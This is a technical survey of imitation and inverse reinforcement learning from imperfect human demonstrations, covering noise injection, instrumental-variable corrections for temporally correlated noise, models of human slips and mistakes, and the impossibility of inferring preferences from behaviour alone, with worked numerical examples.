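The undisturbed half of the recordings matters too, because random noise across many motors is almost never close to zero in all of them, so disturbed recordings surround the expert's normal path but rarely follow it. Two smooth policies can differ within that gap by an amount proportional to σ². Zhang and colleagues prove that learning from disturbed recordings alone can leave a squared error proportional to σ⁴. In their experiments, the exact mix of disturbed and undisturbed recordings made little difference once there were enough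 disturbed ones.

On a simulated cheetah, fixed noise of this kind did about as well as DAgger and DART, without any rounds of retraining. Laskey and colleagues had found that untuned noise worked badly and led to unsafe policies. The difference in the amount of noise probably explains much of the disagreement. Their untuned noise had a standard deviation of 1 for every motor, while Zhang and colleagues' largest noise on the cheetah, whose commands run from −1 to 1, was about 0.4 per motor.

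Noise injection is less necessary when the machine is stable by itself. Many robot arms have a built-in controller that steers the hand to a requested position and corrects small errors. For such systems, Zhang and colleagues prove that the learner can keep errors from compounding by predicting a short sequence of actions and executing it without checking the state between actions. The same method failed badly on the cheetah, which lacks this stability.

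### What changes when the log holds the executed action

Zhang and colleagues also trained a learner on the disturbed actions, with the same noise of about 0.4 per motor, and call the result "catastrophic". The same disturbances improved performance when the learner was trained on the intended actions instead.

This is consistent with the earlier result that squared error averages the noise away, because that result holds only with enough data. When the balanced machine is at 5 mm, the operator commands −6 mm. If another disturbance of +5 mm changes the executed action to −1 mm and the log stores that value, the operator seems to barely correct. A robot that copied this ratio of −1 to 5 would never bring the machine back. Over n steps, the typical error in the estimated correction is about 1/√n, so 100 steps would be plenty for this machine.

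A policy for a humanoid is harder to fit. In the simulation that Laskey and colleagues used, 376 numbers describe the humanoid's state, so even a policy that takes a simple weighted sum of them has 376 weights for each motor. With 1,000 recorded steps and noisy labels, the typical error in the fitted action is about 0.6 times the noise. The error is zero if the labels are clean and the expert's actions are also a weighted sum of the state.

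Even if the intended actions were recorded in the chain with dead ends, only one recording in 27,000 would reach the last state. Injecting noise helps the learner learn to recover only where recovery is possible, which is why Zhang and colleagues have to assume that the expert can return to the path.

An operator's natural tremor, like injected noise, takes the robot to nearby states where the operator has to correct, but it also corrupts the record of the correction. The addition experiments of Sriraman and colleagues show signs of this trade-off. They varied the number of terms from 3 to 31 and the noise from 0 to 0.2. In some of the intermediate settings, cloning learned faster from slightly noisy texts than from clean ones. They compare this to the benefit of injected noise. With longer sums and more noise, the damage outweighed the benefit.

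## Noise that persists from one action to the next

Averaging removes an operator's tremor only if each slip is independent of the ones before it. Wind breaks this condition because gusts usually last for more than one time step. A gust that pushes a drone left of its course will usually push the next action to the left too. The recordings then show a drone that is too far left and keeps moving left, and a learner that doesn't observe the wind may infer that the pilot steers left in that position.

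Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) study this problem in *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise*. Besides wind, they mention a car with sticky brakes and a person whose controls include automatic assistance. In each case a hidden cause affects both the state and the recorded action. Statisticians call such a cause a confounder.

### A correction that comes out half as strong

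Suppose a machine's position s should stay at zero, and the operator intends to cancel half of any deviation at each step:

s_{t+1} = s_t + u_t

a_t = −0.5 s_t

u_t = a_t + e_t + e_{t−1}

The disturbances e are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Each one affects two actions in a row. Substituting the second and third lines into the first gives

s_{t+1} = 0.5 s_t + e_t + e_{t−1}

The disturbance e_{t−1} is part of u_t. It is also part of s_t, because it moved the machine one step earlier, so Cov(s_t, e_{t−1}) = 1. The variance V of the position then satisfies

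V = 0.25 V + 2 + 2 × 0.5 × 1

which gives V = 4. The covariance between position and recorded action is

Cov(s_t, u_t) = −0.5 × 4 + 1 = −1

Behavioural cloning with squared error divides this covariance by the variance and gets a gain of −1/4 = −0.25, half the intended correction. More recordings make this estimate more precise but do not correct it. If the noise were independent from step to step, the extra 1 in the covariance would disappear and cloning would recover the intended gain of −0.5.

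A robot with the cloned gain takes nine steps in still air to reduce a 10 mm deviation to below 1 mm, compared with four for the intended gain. In the original wind, its average squared deviation is 8 instead of 4.

A latent-variable model doesn't help if it treats the noise as independent across steps. With Gaussian noise, its best-fitting gain is also −0.25. When noise persists, the other steps carry information about a_t because they help to reveal the disturbance in u_t.

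### Using the previous position

An instrumental variable, or instrument, is a variable that moves the state for reasons unrelated to the hidden cause. It has to meet three conditions:

- **Independence:** it is unrelated to the hidden disturbance in the recorded action.
- **Exclusion:** it affects the recorded action only through the current state.
- **Relevance:** it is related to the current state.

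Swamy and colleagues use the previous state. In the example, s_{t−1} was fixed before e_{t−1} occurred, so it is independent of both disturbances in u_t. The operator looks only at the current position, so s_{t−1} affects a_t only through s_t. It is also relevant, since a machine that was far from zero a moment ago is probably still some way off. The two covariances are

Cov(s_{t−1}, s_t) = 0.5 × 4 + 1 = 3

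Cov(s_{t−1}, u_t) = −0.5 × 3 + 0 = −1.5

The ratio is −1.5/3 = −0.5, which is the intended gain. The second line has a zero where cloning had a 1. With 1,000 recorded steps, the typical error of this estimate is about 0.04, far less than cloning's bias of 0.25.

The learner did not need to know the size or shape of the noise, but it relied on the noise being added to the intended action. Swamy and colleagues note that without this assumption, the learner can only infer limits on the policy from the recordings.

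### DoubIL and ResiduIL

A real policy is seldom a single gain, so Swamy and colleagues look for a function π that satisfies

E[u_t − π(s_t) | s_{t−1}] = 0

for every previous state. The policy may miss individual recorded actions, but its errors must average zero among all steps that started from the same place.

DoubIL, which needs a simulator, works as follows:

1. Clone the recordings in the ordinary way. The resulting policy is biased, but it correctly describes how often each action follows each state.
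2. Start the simulator from a recorded s_{t−1}, let the cloned policy act with fresh noise, and note the simulated next state. Repeat this several times.
3. Fit a new policy whose average output over those simulated states matches the recorded action u_t.

The simulated states contain new disturbances, unrelated to the one in u_t. The averaging in step 3 is necessary. In the example, a learner that fitted each recorded action to a single noisy simulated state would get a gain of −0.28, hardly better than cloning. The paper's short listing of the algorithm omits the averaging, but the derivation includes it, and the experiments used four simulated states per action, or eight for the ant.

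ResiduIL needs only the recordings. It sets the policy against an adversary f that sees the previous state and tries to predict the policy's error:

min over π, max over f, of E[2(u_t − π(s_t)) f(s_{t−1}) − f(s_{t−1})²]

The adversary's best choice is the average error given s_{t−1}, so the policy can make the result zero only by satisfying the condition above. With the cloned gain of −0.25, the adversary would detect that the recorded action after a position of 4 is on average 0.75 more negative than the policy's. With a gain of −0.5, it would detect no average error.

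Both methods come with a guarantee about reward. If ε is the root-mean-square of the average errors given the previous state, rewards lie between −1 and 1, and the task has T steps, then

expert's return − learner's return ≤ c κ ε T²

The constant c measures how much a small shift in an action changes the distribution of executed actions, and is ½ for standard Gaussian noise. The ill-posedness constant κ is the largest possible ratio between a policy's true error and the error visible through the instrument. In the example with Gaussian disturbances, κ is one divided by the correlation between s_{t−1} and s_t, which is 1.33. The bound assumes that the expert is deterministic and that the robot's actions are subject to the same kind of noise as the demonstrations. It is also loose, allowing a loss of 27 points out of a possible 400 when c = ½, κ = 1.33, ε = 0.001 and there are 200 steps.

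### Experiments and a check on the data

Swamy and colleagues tested both methods on simulated experts, with noise added to each action as the sum of a new Gaussian draw and the previous step's draw. In LunarLander, a spacecraft landing task, both methods matched the expert's intended actions more closely than cloning did, especially with few recordings. Both methods also did better on states from flights without noise, which the theory doesn't guarantee.

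On HalfCheetah and Ant, both methods clearly beat cloning on every measure and came close to the expert's reward given enough data. The disturbances were severe, with standard deviations of 3 for HalfCheetah and 2 for Ant, when commands to these robots normally range from −1 to 1. The results are averages of only four runs, and the noise followed exactly the pattern that the methods assume. The experiments confirm that the correction works when its assumptions hold, but they don't test it on a real pilot flying in wind.

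Comparing the two kinds of estimate is also a check for persistent noise. Swamy and colleagues prove that, with enough data and a valid instrument, the cloned policy minus the instrumental one equals the average hidden disturbance in each state. In the example, the difference is −0.25s − (−0.5s) = 0.25s, so at a position of 4 the disturbance still affecting the action averages 1. They used such differences on LunarLander to map where the noise had the most influence. A large difference can also mean that the instrument is invalid, so this check alone isn't enough to decide which estimate to trust.

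### When the disturbance lasts longer

If each disturbance affects three actions instead of two, the previous state contains part of the noise in the current action. The learner therefore has to go back two steps for a valid instrument, and an older state is less informative about the current one. The table extends the example, with each disturbance adding equally to every action it affects.

| Actions affected by each disturbance | Cloned gain | Latest valid instrument | Correlation with s_t | κ | Steps needed for a typical error of 0.05 |
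|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.25 | s_{t−1} | 0.75 | 1.3 | 620 |
| 3 | −0.16 | s_{t−2} | 0.56 | 1.8 | 1,300 |
| 4 | −0.11 | s_{t−3} | 0.43 | 2.3 | 2,600 |
| 6 | −0.07 | s_{t−5} | 0.28 | 3.6 | 7,800 |

Longer-lasting noise makes the correction both more necessary and more demanding. Swamy and colleagues found that a bound on κ grew in the same way for a simulated brick sliding on ice.

An instrument that is too recent removes only part of the bias. When each disturbance affects three actions, using s_{t−1} as the instrument gives a gain of −0.34. In *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables*, Zeng, Nie and colleagues (2025) made each disturbance last for three actions without changing the instrument, and found that DoubIL and ResiduIL performed much worse.

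Their remedy is to try s_{t−1}, s_{t−2} and so on until one passes a test. For each candidate, the learner fits a policy and checks whether the leftover errors are statistically independent of the candidate. With enough data, the test picked a valid instrument more than 80% of the time in all their settings. But Zeng and colleagues prove that the test can't work when everything is linear and Gaussian, as in the example here. The fit makes the errors uncorrelated with s_{t−1} whether or not s_{t−1} is valid, and for Gaussian variables that implies independence.

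Comparing estimates from several instruments can still reveal the problem. With three affected actions, the estimate is −0.34 using s_{t−1} but −0.5 using either s_{t−2} or s_{t−3}. Zeng and colleagues' policies beat DoubIL and ResiduIL even in tests without confounding, where there was no bias to remove, so some of their advantage must come from something other than the choice of instrument.

No instrument helps if the noise fades gradually and never quite ends. Suppose one operator intends a gain of −0.5, and the noise at each step is 90% of the previous noise plus a fresh disturbance. A second operator intends a gain of −0.1, and the noise carries over at 50% instead. The two produce recordings with exactly the same distribution. In both cases, estimates from older and older instruments settle at −0.1, which is the second operator's gain but far from the first's. Recovering the intended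 gain requires knowing that the noise ends after some number of steps, or at least how quickly it fades.

### Causes that the expert can see

Sometimes the expert knows something that the recordings leave out. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, allow for this as well as for persistent noise. Their example is an airline whose staff set profit margins with the season in mind, while operating costs that they don't know about also change the final price. Writing x for what the expert sees and the learner doesn't, the executed action is

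u_t = π(s_t, x_t) + ε_t

The learner can't reproduce a response to x_t directly, so it aims for the expert's average response given the history of states and actions. To remove the noise, it uses the history up to k steps ago as the instrument, where k is the number of steps the noise lasts. The method, DML-IL, first learns to generate the most recent k steps from the older history, then fits a policy to the generated histories.

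The assumptions are that the executed action is the intended action plus noise ε, that ε averages zero and is independent of the noise k steps earlier, and that past behaviour reveals something about the hidden state x_t. The bound on lost reward has a separate term for whatever the history doesn't reveal.

The instrument condition alone doesn't determine the policy here, because the policy can also use the history. A policy that ignores the last k steps and predicts the recorded action from the older history satisfies the condition exactly, however poorly it reacts to the present. If the learner can consider such a policy, the ill-posedness constant in the bound is infinite, so the learner's policies must be restricted to exclude it.

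Shao and colleagues tested DML-IL on simulated ticket pricing and on three simulated robots that had to follow a changing target speed known only to the expert. It earned more reward than the other learners they compared. ResiduIL removed much of the noise but could not infer the season or the speed, and cloning did badly with or without the history. When the noise on ticket prices lasted 20 steps, DML-IL lost most of its advantage over ResiduIL, because a history that old contains little information about the current season.

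The experiments also tested what happens when the user sets k too low. The true value of k was 10, and a score of 1 matches the expert's performance without noise.

| k given to the learner | HalfCheetah | Ticket pricing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| 6 | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

The noise in these tests was a moving average, so its correlation shrinks steadily over the ten steps, and setting k slightly too low leaves only a little correlation. Setting k too high is safer for validity but weakens the instrument. Shao and colleagues say that the right k generally can't be determined from data, and that the user has to choose it from knowledge of the task.

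*Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (Bo and Ghassami, 2026) studies hidden states without execution noise. The expert responds to the current state and to a hidden condition from the previous step, such as how slippery the road was. The learner has only a noisy measurement of that condition. The paper assumes that the expert carries out the action they chose, so its method would treat an execution error as a choice.

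The learner's goal is the action that the expert would most often choose in state s if the hidden condition varied as it does in the whole population. For discrete data, the probabilities of the expert's actions are

P(A | Z, s) × P(W | Z, s)⁻¹ × P(W)

where A is the action, W the noisy measurement and Z the previous state. The first two factors are tables estimated separately for each s. This works because both W and Z carry information about the hidden condition. Bo and Ghassami assume that the previous state affects the action only through the current state and the hidden condition. This is an exclusion condition like the one for instruments, but it applies once the hidden condition is held fixed.

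Suppose a doctor escalates treatment only when a patient's lactate is high. Lactate is high in 30% of all patients, but in 80% of those with a fast heartbeat. A policy cloned from heart rate alone would escalate whenever the heartbeat is fast, matching the doctor in 80% of those cases. Bo and Ghassami's target policy would not escalate, because heart rate was never the doctor's reason. The cloned policy is therefore better in the hospital that supplied the data, but the target policy is safer where fast heartbeats have other causes, and the method is meant for such a change of setting. In tests with real intensive-care measurements and simulated treatment decisions, Bo and Ghassami found that their method's error stayed stable when the patients or the measurement process changed, while cloning's error rose.

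Wind can also mislead a learner through its sensors. In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026), a simulated ant walks through a maze in a hidden wind. The expert knows which way its body is facing, but the learner has only a compass that the wind disturbs. The method uses a diagram of what causes what, rather than an instrument, to decide which observations are safe to use, and it drops the compass. On the larger ant maze, the better of two new methods succeeded 59% of the time after the wind changed, compared with 56% for the expert. Four standard methods that kept the compass never succeeded. They had done about as well as the methods without the compass when the wind matched the demonstrations, so testing a robot only under its training conditions would have missed the problem.

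### A demonstrator who notices the wind

The exclusion condition is doubtful for a skilled pilot, who may feel the wind and correct for it. The pilot would then be responding to the particular gust, not just planning for the usual amount of noise. Whether the previous state still works as an instrument depends on how the pilot detects the gust.

Suppose, in the original example, that the operator feels the continuing disturbance e_{t−1} directly and cancels half of it:

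a_t = −0.5 s_t − 0.5 e_{t−1}

The previous position is still independent of e_{t−1}, so the instrument again gives −0.5 as the response to position. Cloning gives −0.29.

Now suppose that the operator can't feel the wind and works it out from memory. They compare the current position with where the last intended action should have put the machine, assume that the same push will come again, and subtract all of it:

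a_t = −0.5 s_t − (s_t − s_{t−1} − a_{t−1})

The previous position now affects the intended action directly, so exclusion fails. The bracket equals e_{t−1} + e_{t−2}, which leaves

u_t = −0.5 s_t + e_t − e_{t−2}

Correcting in this way helps the operator, whose average squared deviation falls from 4 to 2. But the covariances become

Cov(s_{t−1}, s_t) = 0.5

Cov(s_{t−1}, u_t) = −0.5 × 0.5 − 1 = −1.25

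and the instrumental estimate is −2.5. A robot with that gain would turn every deviation into one 1.5 times as large on the other side, and soon lose control. Cloning gives −0.75, which is also wrong but at least keeps the machine stable.

In this case, going back one more step corrects the estimate. The position s_{t−2} has a covariance of −0.75 with s_t and 0.375 with u_t, so the ratio is −0.5. This works only because the operator remembers just one step back. If a pilot judges the wind from the whole flight so far, every earlier state influences the next command, and no past state satisfies exclusion.

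A wind that stays constant throughout a flight is better treated as a hidden state that the pilot knows. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) studies experts with this kind of knowledge, such as drivers who slow down because they have heard a forecast of ice. A learner that clones the expert's response to the whole history can make mistakes because it treats its own past actions as if an informed expert had chosen them. For example, if it happens to be driving fast, it would infer that there is no ice.

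Their solution is to infer the hidden condition only from how the world responded to each action:

P(condition | history) ∝ P(condition) × Πₜ p(s_{t+1} | s_t, u_t, condition)

The formula leaves out the probability of the actions themselves. A drone would estimate the wind from how far it drifted after each command, then respond as the pilot did in such a wind. To learn how drift depends on the wind, the practical version of Vuorio and colleagues' method needs the drone to explore the environment itself, so recordings of the pilot are not enough.

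## Human errors that a perturbed action cannot represent

A gust of wind or an unsteady hand can spoil a well-chosen action, but people also choose the wrong action and carry it out as intended. Psychologists call a good intention badly carried out a slip, and a wrong intention a mistake.

*Categorization of Action Slips* (Norman, 1981) examines about 1,000 incidents in which people did something other than what they intended. It excludes errors in setting goals, making decisions and solving problems. The University of New Mexico's medical course *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement* quotes similar definitions from the psychologist James Reason (1990). Reason judges the plan and its execution separately, so one action can contain an error in each. A physician who writes 5 mg when they mean 0.5 mg has made a slip, and one who carefully applies the wrong dosing formula has made a mistake.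 A physician who uses the wrong formula and then misplaces the decimal point has made both.

The equation u = a + ε models the executed action u as the intended action a plus noise ε. The noise term covers slips, where a person fails to do what they intended, but not mistakes, where the intention itself is wrong. A learner that removes the noise perfectly will therefore still recover the mistaken action.

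### Slips that follow a habit

Even slips don't always look like random noise. Norman describes setting out for the fish store on a road that also leads home, missing the turn, and arriving home without fish. In the chapter *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, Reason estimates that habits take over like this in about 40% of absent-minded slips. In one such case in 1982, a Welsh bus driver took a double-decker along a route they normally drove in a single-decker. The bus hit a low railway bridge, and six people died.

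If a tremble model treats slips as independent, the learner will infer the wrong goal from the trip home. Suppose that after missing the turn, the driver passes four more junctions where someone who wanted fish would turn back. If η = 0.05 and a slip selects either of two roads with equal probability, the chance of slipping onto the wrong road is 2.5% at each junction and about one in 2.6 million at all four. The learner will therefore infer that the driver wanted to go home. A better model would let a single slip last until the driver notices it.

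### A typo, a chess move, a detour and a cigarette

The noise model works well for a simple typo. Suppose a writer who has typed "th" means to type "e" next 60% of the time and "w" once in 10,000 times, and a finger aimed at "e" hits "w" once in 200 times. If the recording shows "thw", the chance that the writer meant "the" is about 97%. The model does worse when someone types "form" for "from". Norman treats typing letters in the wrong order as a single slip, but a model with independent noise has to treat it as two separate misses, "o" for "r" and then "r" for "o", even though those keys aren't neighbours.

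A chess player who doesn't look far enough ahead might capture a pawn, worth 1 point, and lose a bishop, worth 3. The capture leaves the player 2 points worse off than a quiet move would have, but it was the move they intended. After one such game, a learner that is given the player's goal of winning may wrongly treat the capture as a slip in execution.

If the player repeats the error, the learner gets the goal wrong too. Suppose the player chooses by the Boltzmann model with β = 1, but sees only the pawn. They then capture it 73% of the time. A uniform tremble between two moves produces an unintended move at most half the time, so the learner must count many of the captures as intended. If the learner uses the same Boltzmann formula but assumes that the player saw everything, it will conclude that the player doesn't care about losing a bishop.

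A better model limits how far the player can search. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues model people who plan a little, act and then plan again. Their method can infer a goal even from a plan that fails.

A taxi driver who takes a longer route because the meter is running does so deliberately, so the detour is neither a slip nor a mistake. If the detour has five turns and the chance of each wrong turn is 2%, independent slips would produce it about once in 300 million trips. The learner will therefore explain the detour by changing the reward, and if the reward includes only travel time, it will infer a low penalty for slow roads. Zheng and colleagues' method would give the trip a low reliability and mostly ignore it. That helps when learning what passengers want, but it discards the driver's real preference. Including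 the fare in the reward would allow the learner to represent that preference.

The smoker who wants to quit is the hardest case. People often weigh the near future too heavily, and researchers model this with hyperbolic discounting, which might divide the value of something d days away by 1 + 0.2d. Suppose a cigarette gives 1 unit of pleasure now and does 3 units of harm in 30 days. Today the harm feels like 3/7, or 0.43, so the person smokes. For a cigarette a year from now, the pleasure feels like 0.014 and the harm like 0.038, so the person sincerely plans not to smoke it.

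A person doesn't reach for a cigarette 15 times a day by accident, so the noise model treats smoking as intended. If it also ignores discounting, it estimates the harm to health at below 1, when the true value is 3. A learner that knew the discounting formula would infer from the smoking only that the harm is below 7, and from the wish to quit that it is above about 1.1. That range includes the true value, but the learner would still have to decide whether today's preference or the long-term one should count as what the smoker wants, since the smoker's behaviour shows both.

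People who foresee their own temptation are also easy to misread. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) simulated two hyperbolic discounters on a grid. The naive one headed for a large reward but stopped at a small one on the way. The sophisticated one expected to give in to the small reward, so it took a longer and more dangerous path to avoid it. A learner that assumed ideal planning might conclude that the sophisticated agent disliked the small reward.

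### Why inferring values needs a model of error

Paul Christiano argued in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015) that this difficulty would remain even with unlimited data and computing power. The "easy" problem supplies a complete table of what a person would do after any series of observations, and the task is to find out roughly what the person wants. The argument runs as follows:

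1. Many important uses of AI require better decisions than the best human experts make.
2. A perfectly accurate model of a person's behaviour only reproduces that behaviour, errors included.
3. To do better by the person's own standards, a system needs a model of error that separates what to keep from what to discard.
4. The usual models of error are random noise or choices that lean towards better actions, but human decisions come from many interacting processes and aren't rational choices with noise added.
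5. Predictive accuracy can't select a better model of error, because it doesn't show which parts of a decision were good.

So inferring values well enough to outperform people needs something beyond better prediction, and random noise can't supply it.

The first premise limits the argument's scope. Christiano accepts that simple error models have been good enough in narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another. Lowering a disk onto a pole is another such task, because the operator knows what to do and needs only a steadier hand. In designing a city or running a company, removing execution noise makes a person carry out their plans more steadily but does not improve the plans.

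The fourth premise is empirical, and the evidence on habits supports it even for slips. The argument depends most on the fifth premise, because if some measure of fit could identify the right account of human error, enough data would solve the problem.

### A theorem about reward and planning

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a formal version of the fifth premise. It describes a person by a reward R and a planner p, a rule that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill and bias, and the person's behaviour is the policy π = p(R). The paper assumes that the learner knows π exactly in every state.

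For any policy π and any reward R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π, because p can be the planner that outputs π whatever the reward is. Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any reward. Observing the person in more situations can resolve some of the usual ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning, but not this one, which remains even if the learner knows what the person would do in every situation.

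A natural response is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by K, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. Any pair that fits the behaviour contains a recipe for π, which is to run p on R. Therefore

K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + a small constant

Three absurd pairs need only a few more instructions than π itself:

- a planner that always outputs π, with a reward of zero everywhere
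- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else

These pairs are therefore about as simple as any explanation can be. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward also takes only a few instructions, so describing someone as pursuing R with certain biases is about as simple as describing them as pursuing −R and planning perversely. A learner can't use simplicity to determine whether the smoker loves smoking or hates it.

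The result requires a "reasonable" programming language, in which short programs can carry out these small steps. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the pair people would recognise as true is more complex than the absurd ones. They argue for this without proving it, citing the many details of human bias and the variation in what people and cultures consider rational. If the conjecture were false, the true pair and the absurd ones would still be about equally simple, so simplicity would give no reason to pick the true pair. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't remove the problem.

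Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result by Tom Everitt and others to show how badly a system that acts on the inferred reward could perform. Whatever policy the system follows, some possible reward makes its loss at least half the largest possible loss.

No practical learner searches through every conceivable planner. VILD, for instance, assumes near-optimal intentions with noise added. The theorem implies that behaviour alone can't justify such an assumption, not that the assumption is wrong.

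### Learning the planner from examples

Shah and colleagues tried to assume as little as possible. They assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks, and added either that the learner knows what the person wanted in some of the tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

The planner is a neural network that takes a map and a reward and outputs a policy. In one version, the network trains on 7,000 demonstrated policies whose rewards are known, and the learner then searches for the rewards that best explain another 1,000 policies. In the other version, the network first learns to imitate an optimal agent, and the learner then adjusts the network and the rewards together.

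The tests used 14 × 14 mazes and 12 simulated demonstrators. Six were an optimal agent, the two hyperbolic discounters, a short-sighted planner, and two agents that misjudged how reliably their moves would succeed. The other six were the same agents with Boltzmann noise. The score was the reward earned by planning optimally with the inferred reward, as a share of the maximum.

| How the learner treats the planner | Average score |
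|---|---|
| Assumes it is optimal | 67% |
| Assumes it is Boltzmann | 80% |
| Learns it from tasks with known rewards | 90% |
| Starts near optimal and adjusts | 86% |
| Learns it with neither assumption | 3% |

The last row is what we would expect from the theorem, and it also supports Christiano's fifth premise. With an optimal demonstrator, the learner in that row learned an almost useless reward, yet it predicted 72% of the actions correctly after the maze walls had moved, compared with 64% for the learner that started near optimal.

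Learning the planner gave higher scores on average than assuming the wrong one, but the neural network's planning errors cancelled much of the benefit. For optimal demonstrators, replacing the network with an exact planner raised the score from about 87% to 98%. The exact planner assumed optimal behaviour, yet it also scored at least 96% for four of the five biased demonstrators without noise, because finding the best square was usually enough. It scored only 9% with an unbiased but noisy demonstrator. No people took part, so the experiments did not test how well the method handles real human biases.

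### Assumptions and other evidence

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from their theorem that people must share "normative assumptions" that don't come from behaviour alone, since people often agree about what others want and when they are being irrational. One such assumption is "people are usually close to optimal", and another is "the smoker's long-term preference counts for more". A designer has to choose these assumptions, but can keep them few and state them openly.

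Another source of evidence is how a person reached a decision. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker with Bob and has a strong hand, but Bob is betting with great confidence. Alice calls. She may want the money and expect to win based on her cards, or she may want to please Bob by letting him win and expect to lose based on his confidence. A learner could tell which from the steps of her reasoning, but it is hard to know what a process in a person's brain represents. Asking Alice would be easier, but then the learner has to assume that she is honest and knows her own motives.

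A known bias can even help a learner infer rewards. *Human irrationality* describes a case in which a rational person avoids a hole whatever rewards lie beyond it, so their path reveals nothing about those rewards. An optimistic person risks the hole and heads for the larger reward, so a learner that accounts for the optimism can tell which reward is larger.

Recent papers work around the ambiguity in other ways. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) aims to make reward learning robust when the data leave several rewards possible. The bound on losses implies that this can't achieve much while every reward is still possible, so some assumption must first rule some of them out. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tries to change how people express preferences so that their answers fit the learner's model. *Learning the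 Preferences of a Learning Agent* deals with a demonstrator who is still learning. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) deals with the related problem of prediction.

### A reward bias for each demonstrator

Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, allow people to be wrong about the reward as well as inconsistent. Their method, IRLEED, describes the true reward as a weighted sum of features, θᵀf(s, u). Demonstrator i acts on a distorted version with weights θ + bᵢ, where bᵢ is that person's reward bias. A precision βᵢ sets how consistently they choose. There is no execution noise, so the recorded action u is the chosen one:

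πᵢ(u | s) = exp(βᵢ(Qᵢ(s, u) − Vᵢ(s)))

Vᵢ(s) = (1/βᵢ) log Σ_u exp(βᵢ Qᵢ(s, u))

Here Qᵢ is the softened value from maximum causal entropy, computed with the distorted reward. The learner looks for the θ, biases and precisions that maximise the log likelihood of all the recordings:

L = Σᵢ Σ_recordings of i [log p(s₁) + Σₜ log πᵢ(uₜ | sₜ) + Σₜ log p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, uₜ)]

Let gᵢ be the demonstrator's average feature totals minus those the model predicts for them. If everyone supplies the same number of recordings, the gradients are, up to a constant factor,

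∂L/∂θ = Σᵢ βᵢ gᵢ

∂L/∂bᵢ = βᵢ gᵢ

∂L/∂βᵢ = (θ + bᵢ)ᵀ gᵢ

Precise demonstrators have more influence on the shared reward. If the model's policy earns more of a person's distorted reward than the person did, the learner lowers its estimate of that person's precision.

The gradient for θ is the sum of the gradients for the biases, so any improvement in fit from changing θ could also come from changing the biases. Suppose there is one feature, both precisions are known to be 1, and two people act on weights of 3 and 5. A true weight of 4 with biases of −1 and +1 fits the data as well as a true weight of 0 with biases of 3 and 5, or −4 with biases of 7 and 9. If the precisions are unknown, a weight of 1 with no bias and precisions of 3 and 5 fits too. Beliaev and Pedarsani prove that the true θ maximises the likelihood but is not the only value that does.

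The practical version adds a penalty on large biases. With both precisions fixed at 1, a squared penalty gives the average weight, 4. This in effect assumes that people's biases cancel out. If the true weight is 2, the two people overrate the feature by 1 and 3, but the learner still chooses 4.

In the grid experiments, the biases canceled on average because the researchers drew them at random around zero and generated the demonstrations from IRLEED's own model. IRLEED's policies earned 30% more reward on average than those of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. In one grid, the demonstrators visited a corner more often than its true reward justified. The maximum-entropy method overestimated the corner's reward, and IRLEED removed most of that error.

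The other experiments measured performance rather than the accuracy of the reward. On the spacecraft landing task, with imprecise and biased demonstrators, IRLEED scored 1.28 times as much as the best demonstrator, compared with 0.68 for IQ, the method it builds on. Both methods could practise in the simulator. In the game Space Invaders, adding human recordings to simulated ones raised IRLEED's score from 768 to 910 but left IQ's almost unchanged. The human recordings differed in colour and frame rate, so the gain shows that IRLEED can handle mismatched data, but not that it modelled human bias. Beliaev and Pedarsani give no guarantee that IRLEED finds a better reward than the standard method.

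### What the demonstrator believes

Some mistakes come from false beliefs about what an action will do. Shah and colleagues mention a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. The student wanted to finish on time but misjudged how long the work would take. A learner that attributed the mistake to hyperbolic discounting might instead infer that the student enjoys writing late at night.

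Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, infer the reward r together with p̂(s′ | s, u), the transition rule that the demonstrator believes in. The demonstrator plans with p̂ while the world follows p. Leaving out constants, the learner maximises

E_data[log π(u | s; r, p̂) + λ log p̂(s′ | s, u)]

The first term favors beliefs and reward functions that explain the actions. The second favors beliefs that match what really happened, and λ sets how accurate the learner assumes those beliefs to be.

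Suppose a mountain road is open half the time. Getting through is worth 10 to a driver, being turned back is worth 0, and taking a safe valley road is worth 6. The mountain road is worth 5 on average, so an informed driver takes the valley road. A driver who takes the mountain road either believes that it is open more than 60% of the time or values getting through at more than 12. Data on how often the road is open don't distinguish these explanations, because they show the true odds and not the driver's beliefs. Using a large λ means assuming that the driver knows the odds, and so attributing the choice to the reward.

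Wei and colleagues saw the same trade-off on a 5 × 5 grid where the demonstrator walked to the top-right corner. With λ = 0.001, the learner wrongly inferred that the demonstrator believed in impossible diagonal moves, mostly towards the goal, and spread the reward over distant squares. With λ = 0.5 or 10, it made fewer such errors and placed the reward closer to the corner. A high λ was the right choice in this test because the demonstrator's beliefs were accurate.

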